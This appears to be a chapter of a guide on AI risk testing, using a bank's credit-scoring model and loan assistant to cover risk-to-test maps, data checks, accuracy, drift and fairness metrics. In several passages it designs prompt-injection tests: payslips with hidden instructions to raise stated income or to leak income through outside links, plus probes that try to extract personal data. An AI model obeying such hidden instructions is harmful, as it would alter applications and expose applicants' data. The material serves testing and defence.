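| Input data | Biased or unrepresentative training data; wrong labels; untrustworthy sources; ineffective data governance | Unfair data bias testing; data representativeness testing; label correctness testing; data provenance testing; data governance testing |
| Model | Wrong function learnt; overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely to work well on new data; concept drift; adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause errors | Model performance testing; overfitting testing; drift testing; adversarial testing; metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between outputs |
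| Development | Unsuitable or faulty algorithm; defects in software libraries; poor separation of training and test data | Algorithm suitability review; code review; library implementation testing; model reproducibility testing |

Reid matches groups of risks to groups of tests and pairs only a few individually, such as unfair data bias testing with biased training data, and data governance testing with ineffective governance. Some other pairs are clear from their names, like drift testing for concept drift, but many require judgement. For example, if the same borrowers appear in a bank's training and test data, its model looks more accurate than it is. Reid lists this as a development risk, but no test in the development list is named after it. The bank could search the two datasets for repeated borrowers, which is a check on data.

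Reid also uses "test technique" more loosely than ISO/IEC. The techniques Reid lists for models include exploratory testing, in which testers decide what to try next as they learn about the system. ISO/IEC call this a practice because it does not itself provide a way to derive test cases.

Reid's lists suit the bank's scoring model better than its assistant, and have no entry for a model that reveals personal data. Zhou's map, which is for software features built on language models, covers this risk. It has six categories: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability when something changes, and adversarial misuse. For each category, it gives types of test, the layers to examine and how far testers can automate the work. To test privacy, for example, Zhou suggests putting invented names and record numbers in the system's documents and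 trying to make the assistant reveal them. A program can search the answers for the invented details, so Zhou rates the potential for automation as high. The rating for bias is only medium, because experts have to interpret differences in tone or completeness.

The choice of tests can also depend on who is choosing. As Reid points out, a tester who knows only two techniques has nothing to offer if neither suits the risk. In *Navigating the Landscape of AI Test Methods Using Taxonomy-Based Selection*, Pintz, Schmitz and colleagues (2025) note that the parties to an independent assessment may also have conflicting interests. A supplier, for instance, might argue for a test that its model is likely to pass. Pintz and colleagues propose using a taxonomy to select methods systematically. The bank can also record why it chose each test and which alternatives it rejected, so that an auditor can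 question the choice.

### What an entry contains

An entry has to be detailed enough for another tester to repeat the test and for an auditor to judge the result. The table shows an example entry for instructions hidden in uploaded documents, one of R5's mechanisms.

| Field | What it records | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The harm | R5: Hostile instructions make the assistant alter an application |
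| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | The assistant follows instructions hidden in an uploaded document |
| Test object | What the tester examines | The assistant together with its document reader and its access to applications |
| Probe | The procedure and its conditions | Upload 200 payslips with hidden instructions to raise the stated income, then ask an ordinary question |
| Metric | The number and how to calculate it | Applications changed, divided by payslips uploaded |
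| Threshold | The limit and what happens beyond it | Any change blocks the release |
| Access needed | What the tester must be able to see or use | A test copy of the system with invented applicants |
| Evidence | What the tester keeps | The payslips, the conversations, and each application before and after |
| Owner | Who is responsible | The head of online lending; the security team runs the test |
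| Version | What the result applies to | The versions of the language model, its instructions, the document reader and the risk register |

The test object matters because the same probe can give different results on different parts of the system. If the tester gave the payslips to the language model alone, the model could write that it had raised the income, but there would be no application to change. That result would show that the model follows the instruction, but not whether the bank's other safeguards would stop the edit.

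Galdon Clavell and colleagues use a similar structure at Eticas. Their entry for leaks of personal data contains two mechanisms that have tests, five probes, and two metrics, each with a formula and a rule for interpreting the number. It describes the form of the data an auditor needs but doesn't prescribe a dataset. It also includes a mechanism that Eticas can't test yet, contamination between customers, and leaves its probes blank, which shows a gap that a list of completed tests would not.

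A threshold has little effect unless someone must act on it. Zhou recommends deciding in advance which results will block a release, require further review or start an incident response. If the bank set the threshold after seeing the results, managers under pressure to launch could choose one that the assistant already met. Zhou also advises assigning the design, execution and review of tests to named groups, for instance by separating developers from an independent validation team. Zhou's summary table has no columns for thresholds or owners, although the text calls for both.

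The version field should record the version of the risk definition as well as the software version. Galdon Clavell and colleagues graded a model against version 2.0.0 of their taxonomy, in which the entry for leaks covered personal data. In version 3.0.0, the entry has a new name and also covers confidential business information. Someone who filed the old result under the new name could wrongly conclude that the model had been tested for leaks of trade secrets.

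### Why one risk needs several links

Most systems need a map that allows several tests for each risk, because a risk usually has several mechanisms and one mechanism may need several probes. For example, Galdon Clavell and colleagues use three probes to test whether a model discloses personal data from a conversation. In one, the tester asks for the data without first showing the model an example of such a disclosure. In the other two, the tester first shows it one or three examples. A single probe would not show whether the model's behaviour depends on the examples.

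One test can also provide evidence about several risks. Suppose the hidden text in the 200 payslips also includes an instruction to put the applicant's income in a link to an outside website. The test then provides evidence about both R5 and R4. If the assistant changes no applications but produces 12 such links, it passes for R5 and fails for R4. A single cell reading "passed" or "failed" would leave out one of these results.

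A risk can therefore be linked to several tests, and a test to several risks, so the map needs a separate row for each link, with its own metric and threshold. Drawing on incidents, Zhou similarly recommends treating each category of risk as a separate test objective, even though one adversarial prompt may cause both a factual error and a privacy breach.

Separate rows also make the map easier to update. When the supplier replaces the language model, the bank can find every result that depended on the old one. If a test turns out to be faulty, the bank can find every risk that was assessed with it. However, two rows from the same test are not independent evidence. If the test copy of the document reader skipped hidden text, for example, the assistant would appear safe in both rows.

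### Matching entries to other frameworks

An auditor may also want to know which law or standard an entry relates to. A crosswalk is a table that links one framework's entries to another's and contains no tests. Galdon Clavell and colleagues label the links in their crosswalk with match types from SKOS, a vocabulary for thesauri and other classification schemes. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) defines five match types in its *SKOS Reference*. The last example below is invented, and the others come from the Eticas crosswalk.

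| Match type | Meaning when A is matched to B | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | A and B are very likely interchangeable for a wide range of uses | A: leaks of personal data. B: "revealing personal information in output" in IBM's AI Risk Atlas |
| Close | A and B are similar enough to be interchangeable for some uses | A: worse outcomes for protected groups. B: Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, on data governance |
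| Broad | B is broader than A | A: worse outcomes for protected groups. B: NIST's category of harmful bias and homogenization |
| Narrow | B is narrower than A | A: leaks of personal data. B: Article 15(5) of the AI Act, on attacks against confidentiality |
| Related | A and B are associated in some other way | A: the bank's R6, on unchecked reliance. B: a rule on staff training |

The match type affects how far a test result applies to the other framework. With a broad match, a test of A covers only part of B. For example, comparing outcomes between groups provides no evidence about homogenization, which NIST places in the same category as bias. With a narrow match, some tests of A may be irrelevant to B. If the assistant reveals someone's income in an ordinary conversation, it has leaked personal data without being attacked.

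Two entries matched to the same clause are not necessarily equivalent. According to W3C, only exact matches are transitive, so if A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, A exactly matches C. Close matches are not transitive, because small differences could add up over several links. Galdon Clavell and colleagues closely match the bank's R2, worse outcomes for protected groups, to Article 10. The bank might match R1, unrepresentative training data, to the same article. If software treated R1 and R2 as equivalent because both link to Article 10, it could list a count of older borrowers in the training data as evidence of equal approval.

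Exact matches require care because they carry over from one entry to another. Galdon Clavell and colleagues record leaks of personal data as an exact match for entries in four frameworks. Under W3C's rule, those four entries must also match one another exactly, whether or not anyone has compared them. One of the four is "Prevent PII leakage" (PII means personally identifiable information), a control in AIUC-1, which is a standard that organisations can be assessed against. The control describes what an organisation should do to prevent the harm of a leak, and an organisation could have the control in place and still leak data.

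The researchers are more cautious when matching the entry for worse outcomes for protected groups. It has ten matches in eight frameworks, of which nine are close, one is broad and none are exact. One close match is to a control in ISO/IEC 42001 that requires an impact assessment. They do not call it exact because the entry describes a harm and the control requires an activity. A bank can carry out the assessment and still treat groups unequally, so an auditor who finds the assessment on file also needs evidence about the outcomes.

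### The bank's map

The table below shows the bank's map for its six example risks, with most of the fields left out. It contains twelve mechanisms, seven of which the bank has tested. "Yes" means the bank has run at least one linked test, whatever the result. All details are illustrative.

| Risk | Mechanism | Level or method | Test or other check | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: Unrepresentative training data | Groups are missing from the loan records | Data quality testing | Compare the borrowers in the records with current applicants | Yes |
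| R1 | Labels are wrong, such as a repaid loan recorded as a default | Data quality testing | Check a sample of labels against payment records | No |
| R2: Lower approval of a protected group | Approval is unequal between groups | Model testing | Compare approval rates at the bank's chosen cut-off score | Yes |
| R2 | Two characteristics combine to put people at a disadvantage | Model testing | Compare approval rates for combinations such as age and sex | No |
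| R3: Decline as applicants change | The mix of applicants shifts | Model testing, repeated in production | Compare recent applicants with those in the training data, and check accuracy as repayment results arrive | Yes |
| R4: Disclosure of personal data | The assistant discloses data in conversation | System testing | Ask for an invented applicant's details without logging in as that person | Yes |
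| R4 | The language model recalls training data | Model testing | Enter the beginning of a training record and see whether the model completes it | Yes |
| R4 | Data leak from one customer to another | System testing | Enter invented details in one customer's session and look for them in others | No |
| R5: Hostile instructions alter an application | Someone types the instructions | System testing | Try to make the assistant edit an application without permission | Yes |
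| R5 | Someone hides the instructions in a document | System testing | Upload payslips containing hidden instructions | Yes |
| R6: Loan officers rely on the score unchecked | Officers follow wrong scores | User study | Give officers applications with deliberately wrong scores | No |
| R6 | Officers stop checking applications | Process review | Examine how officers handled past applications | No |

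The bank can test for recall of training data because, in this example, the supplier also trained the language model on some of the bank's past conversations. Testers know what those conversations contained, so they can recognise a real applicant's details in an answer. They can't do this for the rest of the training data, and the entry should state that limit.

The untested mechanisms need different solutions. Checking the labels means going back to the payment records, which takes time but requires no new method. Testers could use a few invented accounts to look for leaks between customers, but finding none would mean little unless the supplier explained where it stores conversations and for how long. Until the bank closes a gap, the entry should record why the gap exists and who accepted the risk.

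### Why R6 requires studying people

A tester can run the scoring model to find out how often the score is wrong, but this cannot test either mechanism of R6, which concerns what loan officers do when it is wrong. A less accurate model may cause few bad decisions if officers usually notice its errors, whereas even rare errors will reach applicants if officers approve whatever it recommends. ISO/IEC include the oversight of AI-supported decisions among the processes of an AI system, so the bank has to examine the officers and their working conditions as well as the software.

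In a user study, the bank could give officers 40 invented applications, including ten with deliberately wrong scores. Half the officers would see the scores, and the other half would decide from the documents alone. Suppose the officers who saw the scores made the wrong decision on 60% of those ten applications, compared with 25% for the others. The bank needs the second figure because officers would misjudge some difficult applications even without seeing the scores. The difference of 35 percentage points is an estimate of the harm done by the wrong scores. The bank should assign officers to the two groups at random, so that one group does not get most of the experienced staff.

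Zhou suggests simulated user studies and shadow deployment for language models that influence clinical work. In shadow deployment, a system runs alongside the existing process but nobody acts on its outputs. This would help the bank measure the accuracy of its scores on real applications, but it would not help with R6, because officers cannot become too reliant on scores they do not use.

A short user study may also miss the second mechanism, that officers gradually stop checking. Officers who know they are being watched may read every document for an afternoon, even if they no longer do so at work. To detect this, the bank needs a process review covering several months. Reviewers could look at how long officers spent on each application, whether they opened the supporting documents before deciding, and how often they overruled the score. They should also ask whether officers have enough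 time and authority to disagree with it. A low overruling rate is ambiguous by itself, since officers may have stopped checking or the scores may have been right.

Methods for testing this kind of risk are less settled than those for data or models. Galdon Clavell and colleagues still classify their category for overreliance and loss of human control as emerging. It has definitions and initial links to other frameworks, but it hasn't been validated enough in practice. The bank will probably have to design much of the study itself, so its map should explain the design in more detail than it would for an established test.

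## Tests for data quality, accuracy, robustness and drift

Two risks on the bank's map concern the scoring model's accuracy at launch and over time: unrepresentative training data (R1) and decline as applicants change (R3). Testers first check the loan records, then the finished model's predictions and, after release, the applications that arrive each week. The assistant can also give wrong answers, but finding them requires partly different tests.

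### Checking the data

To test whether the loan records are representative, a tester must know whom they should represent. TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, asks developers to write this down as an application domain. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) divides the definition into three parts: how the data arise and where people will use the system, which technical conditions an input must meet, and how to draw a sample from the domain. The bank's definition might cover households that apply for a loan of up to $50,000 with a complete form and a readable proof of income, and call for a random sample of applications from the last three months.

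The tester then compares the loan records with a sample of recent applicants. If self-employed people make up 15% of the applicants but only 4% of the records, the bank can collect more records on them or leave their applications to loan officers. The comparison needs only the two datasets. It can't show that the model will misjudge self-employed applicants, because their loans may follow the same pattern as everyone else's.

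Such a count also does not show that outcomes are missing for refused applicants. If the bank's officers used to approve only the safest self-employed applicants, the records make self-employed people look safer than they are, and raising their share to 15% would not change that.

To test the labels, the tester draws a random sample of loans and compares each recorded outcome with the payment history. If 12 of 400 labels are wrong, the error rate is 3%, which may be tolerable if the errors are scattered but not if all 12 concern joint loans. The tester also checks how the label is defined, because comparing labels with payment histories doesn't reveal a poor definition. If "repaid" means that the borrower has not defaulted so far, a loan granted last month is correctly labeled as repaid, and the model learns that recent borrowers are safe.

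Reid lists several other data tests. The table shows how the bank could run four of them.

| Test | How the tester runs it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints on values | Count empty fields, negative incomes and applicants under 18 | A wrong value that looks plausible |
| Outliers | Review the most extreme incomes and loan amounts by hand | Errors in the middle of the range |
| Provenance | Trace a sample of records back to the system that produced them | Mistakes that staff made when they first entered the data |
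| Data pipeline | Send known records through the preparation steps and compare the result with a hand calculation | Faults that occur only with rare formats |

### Accuracy on held-out data

An accuracy test runs the finished model on held-out data, which are past cases with known outcomes that the developers did not use in training. For example, a bank could train its model on loans from 2019 to 2023 and test it on loans from 2024. If it split all the loans at random instead, the model would learn from some 2024 loans before predicting others, an advantage it will not have in use.

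Schweighofer and colleagues count this among several forms of data leakage, which in machine learning means that a model gains information during development that it should not have, not that personal data has leaked. In one case, researchers trained a model to detect pneumonia on 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. They first split the images at random, so the same patients appeared in both the training and test data and the model could recognise them. When they later kept all of each patient's images in one set, performance fell. At the bank, a field for payment reminders would cause a similar problem, because it contains data in old records but is always empty when someone applies. A tester can look for such fields by training a small model on each field alone and investigating any that predicts repayment almost perfectly.

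The tester also needs a baseline to compare the result with. The bank's model is right for 91% of past loans, but if 92% of borrowers repaid, a rule that predicted repayment for everyone would be right more often. *Statement 26* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI includes testing against a reference system, such as manual processing or an earlier version, for cases without a full specification. The tester should also report the two kinds of error separately, because approving applicants who then default and refusing applicants who would have repaid harm different people.

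An overall accuracy figure can hide a failing segment. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that inspects metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. It could reach 80% accuracy by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. At the bank, the model might be right for 94% of employees, who file 85% of applications, but only 74% of the self-employed, who file the rest, and still average 91%. The tester should therefore report accuracy by employment type, region and loan size. Comparisons between legally protected groups need further measures, which the next section covers.

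Overfitting appears as a gap between accuracy on the training data and on held-out data. If the model scores 99% on the first and 91% on the second, it has partly memorised the records. The gap alone does not show whether the model is acceptable, since a model that scored 88% on both would have no gap but make more errors on new applicants. A small gap is also weak evidence against overfitting if the held-out data have leaked into training, or if developers have tried fifty versions and kept the one that did best on those data. *Testing ML-based Systems* (Grossmann, Wiesbrock and Motta, 2021) advises separating testing from model building technically and organisationally. The bank's validation team could set aside loans that the developers never see and test the model on them once.

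Even a clean test on held-out data shows only how a system performs in similar conditions. *Validation is not enough*, a paper on clinical AI, makes this point about tests on held-out cases, on data from a later period and at another institution. All three are sound ways to estimate performance in conditions like those of the test, but those conditions rarely hold in everyday use.

### TÜV Austria's statistical requirement

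TÜV Austria requires developers to set minimum performance requirements based on the system's purpose, the law and a risk analysis. A statistical test on cases drawn independently from the application domain must then show that the model probably did not meet those requirements by luck.

In an example from Schweighofer and colleagues, the minimum accuracy is 90% and the model gets 94 of 100 cases right. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least this well in 11.7% of such samples. That is above the customary limit of 5%, so the model does not pass. If it gets 188 of 200 cases right, which is also 94%, that share drops to 3.2% and the model passes. A model that fails may still be accurate enough, because the test may have had too few cases to show it.

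Testing a model against several requirements makes it more likely to pass at least one by luck. A model that fell just short of ten requirements would have about a 40% chance of doing so, assuming the tests are independent. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. With ten requirements, the limit for each test becomes 0.5%, and 188 correct cases out of 200 would no longer be enough to pass.

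A random sample of 200 applications would include only about 30 from self-employed people, too few to test a minimum accuracy for that group alone. The bank could sample more of them, but it would then have to weight the results before reporting overall accuracy. People may also disagree about what a written domain covers, such as whether it includes students with a guarantor. For such cases, Schweighofer and colleagues borrow a legal standard and ask how an average informed user would understand the text.

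The bank cannot fully meet this requirement for its scoring model. The model's domain is everyone who applies, but the bank has outcomes only for people who received loans, and the outcomes of recent loans are still unknown. The bank could lend to a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse, but some would end up with debts they cannot repay. Without such a sample, the test supports a claim only about approved applicants, and the bank should say so.

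### Accidental changes to the input

A robustness test measures how much worse a model performs when its inputs differ from what they should be. Some differences are accidental, such as rounding, typing errors and missing fields. Attackers look for the input that does the most damage, so a test for attacks has to search for that input too.

The tester takes held-out applications with known outcomes, introduces one fault at a time and runs the model again. On 5,000 applications, rounding incomes to the nearest thousand might change 20 decisions, and leaving the employer field empty might change 150. If a failed connection to the payroll service replaced every income with zero, the model might refuse 1,900 people it would otherwise have approved. The size of a fault doesn't reliably predict its effect. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues,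 2026) points out that losing an entire group of fields may hardly matter, while slightly outdated values in another field may do serious damage.

Some applications, such as one that lists a mortgage and an income of zero, should go to a loan officer instead of being scored. Schweighofer and colleagues require developers to define such abnormal inputs in advance, collect test data for each kind, and show that the system detects them and falls back on a safe procedure. The bank's tester should therefore check whether such an application reaches a loan officer, as well as any score it gets.

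These tests cover only the faults that somebody thought of, and don't show how often each occurs. Simulated faults may also differ from real ones. In their audits, Schweighofer and colleagues found that some teams had used image filters to imitate certain operating conditions instead of taking pictures under those conditions. The bank can reduce this problem by copying faults from its incident records.

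### Testing without a known right answer

Metamorphic testing can check whether raising an applicant's income ever lowers their score. The tester takes 1,000 applications, raises the income in each by 10%, changes nothing else and compares the scores before and after. If the score falls for 30 applicants, the model has probably learned something odd about certain income levels. The test doesn't need repayment outcomes, so it can include applicants the bank refused, whom the accuracy test has to leave out.

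Each relation needs a justification. Even a plausible one, such as "a larger loan should never raise the score", may be wrong if larger loans come with collateral. The tester must also keep the application consistent when changing the loan amount. If the model uses the ratio of loan to income as a separate field, the tester must recalculate it. A model can satisfy the relation and still be useless, since one that gave everybody the same score would always pass.

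For the assistant, *Statement 26* suggests relations such as the preservation of facts. If an applicant asks about the repayment period in two ways, both answers should give the same number of months. Both could still be wrong, so the tester should also compare some answers with the bank's terms.

Language models have a temperature setting that controls how much their answers vary between runs, but some variation can remain even at a temperature of zero, according to *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025). The paper recommends that testers combine the results of repeated runs differently depending on the requirement. A strict rule has to hold in every run, while a softer one, such as politeness, may only need to hold in most of them.

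A strict rule, such as "The assistant must never tell an applicant that a loan is approved", takes many runs to check. If the assistant breaks the rule in 1% of conversations, 20 independent runs will all pass about 82% of the time, and 300 runs will all pass about 5% of the time. Because repeating one question tests only that question, testers should also vary the wording, add spelling mistakes and ask at different points in a conversation.

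### Two kinds of drift

The scoring model can become less accurate after release in two ways. The inputs may change, for example because more young people apply. Or the link between inputs and outcomes may change, so that people with the same income and employment default more often than before. Rising interest rates could cause both changes.

Sources disagree on what to call these changes. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 defines concept drift in terms of changes in the input data. IEEE's overview, *Concept drift*, uses the term for a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, and calls a change in the inputs alone virtual drift or covariate shift. Leest and colleagues make the same distinction, using the terms "concept drift" and "feature drift". From here on, "input drift" means a change in the inputs and "concept drift" means a change in their relationship to outcomes. An auditor who reads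 that a supplier "tested for concept drift" should ask which kind of change the supplier tested for, because a supplier who follows ISO/IEC's wording may have examined only the inputs.

A tester can look for input drift as soon as loan applications arrive, but detecting concept drift requires loan outcomes, which take months.

### The population stability index

Lenders often measure input drift with the population stability index. The tester divides a field such as income into bands, and compares the share of applicants in each band now (actual) with the share in the training data (expected). The index is the sum over all bands of

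(actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the bank uses three income bands.

| Income band | Expected | Actual | Actual − expected | ln(actual / expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.288 | 0.029 |
| Middle | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 30% | 20% | −0.10 | −0.405 | 0.041 |

The products add up to about 0.07. By convention, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 indicates a moderate shift and a higher value indicates a large one, so this result would not trigger a warning, even though the share of high earners has fallen by a third. These thresholds do not measure how much harm a shift does.

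In real lending data, the index can differ widely between fields. *CredWise* (2026), a framework for credit-risk assessment, compares loans from 2007–2016 with loans from 2018. The index was 0.01 for annual income and 0.33 for the share of available revolving credit that borrowers were using, so a bank that monitored only income would have missed the change in credit use.

Small samples cause false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulates 30 days of monitoring in which the data did not drift. With an alarm limit of 0.2 and 50 cases a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. It did so on about 12 days with 150 cases a day, on fewer than two with 200, and on none with 300 or more. Small samples have this effect because 50 cases spread over ten bands leave about five in each, and chance alone can easily change that count to two or eight. If the bank receives 60 applications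 a day, it should calculate the index weekly or monthly.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that a single small band can also dominate the result. If a band grows from 1% to 8% of applicants, it adds about 0.15 by itself, twice the total in the table. The tester should therefore check each band's contribution before reacting to an alarm.

More seriously, the index contains no information about repayment. If the default rate doubled in every income band while the bands stayed at 30%, 40% and 30%, the index would be zero. The index can be evidence of a shift in the mix of applicants, which is one mechanism on the bank's map, but it can't rule out concept drift.

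### How well drift alarms predict failure

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, compared the index with a model's later performance. They trained a model on 133,814 visits to an Australian emergency department in 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients the hospital would admit. They then tested it quarter by quarter on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The simulation used past records, so nobody acted on the predictions.

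For the patient's main complaint, one of the model's most important inputs, the index was above 0.25 in every quarter but one. The model still ranked patients as well as before. Its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random admitted patient above a random patient who went home, was 0.860 on the 2016–2017 data and averaged 0.875 afterwards. But its calibration got worse. The average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often patients were admitted rose from 0.012 to 0.047. When the researchers added up the probabilities to forecast how many beds the hospital would need, the forecast was off by 7.4 beds a day on average, compared with 4.0 for a model they retrained every six months.

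Performance deteriorated mainly between 2020 and 2022, but the alarm for one input, the patient's main complaint, had been on almost continuously since 2018, so the hospital could not have used it to decide when to act. The index for another input, the time since the patient's last emergency visit, was more useful because it was moderate in 2018 and 2019 and high in most quarters after 2020. But the hospital could not have known in advance which input to watch.

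In lending, a model's calibration can also worsen while its ranking of borrowers holds steady. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), three models ranked borrowers from a later period about as well as before, but their Brier scores (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) were worse by 0.047 to 0.049. If the default rate doubles at every score, the ranking stays the same, but a bank with a fixed cut-off keeps approving people whose risk is now twice what it was willing to accept. The entry for R3 should therefore include a test of calibration.

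*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines an algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to identify patients at high risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. The researchers recalculated the algorithm's scores for more than five million veterans a year. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which corresponds to about 18,288 more false alarms.

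Nineteen inputs had shifted markedly by then, including the numbers of office visits and hospital stays. But performance fell just as much when the researchers retrained the algorithm without those inputs. The yearly counts suggest that it fell because a smaller share of veterans went to hospital or died, 3.0% compared with 3.8% before. In both years the algorithm found about 48% of the patients with these outcomes. As it always flags a tenth of patients, more of those it flagged were bound to be false alarms. About two thirds of the fall came with the scores of December 2019, while most of the input shifts appeared a year later. Someone who monitored only the inputs would probably have noticed the fall late and then tried to correct for the input shifts, which didn't explain it.

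*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) compared an input-drift detector with a monitor of the model's error, averaged over five periods. The drift detector raised an alarm in 38% of the periods when performance had degraded and in 31% of those when it had not, so its alarms were little help in identifying degradation. The error monitor raised an alarm in 96% of the degraded periods and 8% of the others. Radio signals are very different from loans, but the result agrees with the hospital study. Input drift is a reason to investigate, and only a measure of error can show whether the model has become worse.

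### Monitoring before the outcomes arrive

A loan model's error on current applicants is unknown for months. One way to estimate it sooner is to reweight past cases with known outcomes until they resemble current applicants, then calculate the error on the weighted cases. This assumes that the link between inputs and outcomes has not changed, so it cannot detect concept drift.

The method can also mislead if the data are faulty. Leest and colleagues tested it on a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. When customers really became less active, the estimated F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was off by only 0.01. When a simulated data fault changed the recorded activity of half the customers to zero, the estimate was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had changed. The method had treated active customers as inactive ones,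 who cancel more often. Similarly, a bank whose feed of income data failed could conclude that its applicants had become poorer.

So when the index rises, the bank should first check a sample of applications against the original documents. If the data are wrong, the bank has to repair the feed. Retraining the model on the wrong data would make matters worse. If the applicants have changed, the bank can look at early signs of default, such as missed first payments, and repeat the full accuracy test once enough loans have run for a year.

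It should do this by segment, because a shift can help some people and harm others. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of clinical AI, moving a model from community to academic hospitals lowered its AUROC by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older and raised it by 0.07 for younger ones. Schweighofer and colleagues add that some shifts are harmless, for instance if the mix of segments changes but the model still meets its minimum requirements in each. A rise in applications from self-employed people would be harmless only if the model were accurate enough for them, and at 74% accuracy it probably isn't.

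## Tests for unfair treatment

An accuracy test can show that the scoring model makes more errors on self-employed applicants, but it cannot determine whether the bank treats a protected group unfairly (R2). A model can be equally accurate for two groups even if most of its errors in one group are loans to people who default and most of its errors in the other are refusals of people who would have repaid. The tester therefore has to compare decisions as well as accuracy, although some kinds of unfairness do not appear in the decisions.

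### Three harms called bias

Bias can mean unequal outcomes, demeaning portrayals or unfairness that grows through feedback. Approval statistics can reveal unequal outcomes but not whether the assistant talks down to pensioners, so someone has to read its answers. The tester could collect 400 answers to questions from invented applicants of different ages and backgrounds. Members of the groups concerned help decide what counts as demeaning, such as assuming that a pensioner can't use a website. Two readers then label every answer independently. Their agreement has to be corrected for chance, because two readers who each labelled 5% of the answers as demeaning at random would still agree on about 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the readers each label 5% of the answers as demeaning and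 agree on 95% of all answers, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47, which is low enough for the bank to clarify its definition and have the answers labelled again.

Feedback can make a small disadvantage larger. A group with few approvals produces few repayment records, so the next version of the model has less data on the group and may refuse more of its members, some of whom stop applying. Suppose 1,000 members of a group apply in one month and the bank approves 500. A year later, 600 apply and the bank approves 300. The approval rate is 50% both times, but the group receives 40% fewer loans. To notice this, the bank has to track each group's applications and its share of the training data across model versions. It should also compare the trend with other groups, because applications may have fallen for every group.

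### Three ways to compare outcomes

Testers have many metrics for unequal outcomes. Three common ones address different complaints.

| Metric | Calculation | Complaint it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | A group's approval rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate | People in my group get fewer loans |
| Equal true-positive rates | In each group, the share of applicants who would repay that the model approves | The bank refuses more people in my group who would have repaid |
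| Calibration | In each group, the predicted probability of repayment compared with the share who repaid | The same score means something different for my group |

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes the four-fifths rule, which US agencies use in employment to set a threshold for the first metric. The agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but this is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. The bank can use the rule for loans, but it has to justify that choice itself.

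Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply. The figures are illustrative, and assume for now that the tester knows who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants the model approves | 600 | 450 |
| Applicants who would repay | 600 | 450 |
| Approved applicants who would repay | 540 | 405 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 45% |
| True-positive rate | 90% | 90% |

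The selection-rate ratio is 45% / 60% = 0.75, so the model fails the four-fifths rule. The true-positive rates are equal, so the second metric shows no disparity. Both calculations are correct. Members of group B get loans less often, but those who would repay are as likely to get one as members of group A who would repay.

Which result should count depends partly on why fewer people in group B would repay. If past discrimination has lowered their incomes, a model with equal true-positive rates still passes that disadvantage on. But a loan that someone can't repay may leave them worse off than a refusal. More data can't resolve this disagreement, so the bank has to decide, within the law, which complaints its tests must address.

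Equal rates can also be too high. The bank claimed in its assurance case that the model would refuse at most 5% of the applicants in any age band who would have repaid. If A and B are age bands, the model refuses 10% of these applicants in both, which exceeds the limit.

### Why the metrics conflict

To satisfy the first metric, the bank could approve 600 people in group B. Only 450 people in the group would repay, so at least 150 of those loans would default, compared with 60 in group A. The bank could instead approve only 450 people in group A, but it would then refuse at least 150 who would have repaid. Group A's true-positive rate would fall to 75% or less, while group B's would stay at 90%.

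There is a similar conflict among the error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of applicants who would default that the model approves. In the example it is 60 out of 400, or 15%, in group A and 45 out of 550, or about 8%, in group B. This difference follows from the other figures, because

false-positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − q) / q] × t,

where p is the share of applicants who would repay, q is the share of approved applicants who repay, and t is the true-positive rate. In both groups q and t are 90%, but p is 60% in group A and 45% in group B, so the false-positive rates must differ. As long as the model approves some people who would repay and some who would default, it cannot equalise q, t and the false-positive rate between groups that repay at different rates.

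Calibration is a weak safeguard if used alone. If the model gave every member of group B a 45% chance of repaying, its scores would be perfectly calibrated, since 45% of them would repay. But a lender using a 50% cut-off would refuse the whole group, including the 450 people who would have repaid.

### How many applicants a comparison needs

A ratio of 0.75 is an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of applicants. With n applicants in each group and approval rates a and b, an approximate 95% interval for the natural logarithm of the ratio is

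ln(b / a) ± 1.96 × √[(1 − a) / (n × a) + (1 − b) / (n × b)].

Converting the ends back to ratios gives the following intervals for approval rates of 60% and 45%.

| Applicants per group | Approximate 95% interval | Wholly below 0.8? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57–0.98 | No |
| 1,000 | 0.69–0.82 | No |
| 4,000 | 0.72–0.78 | Yes |

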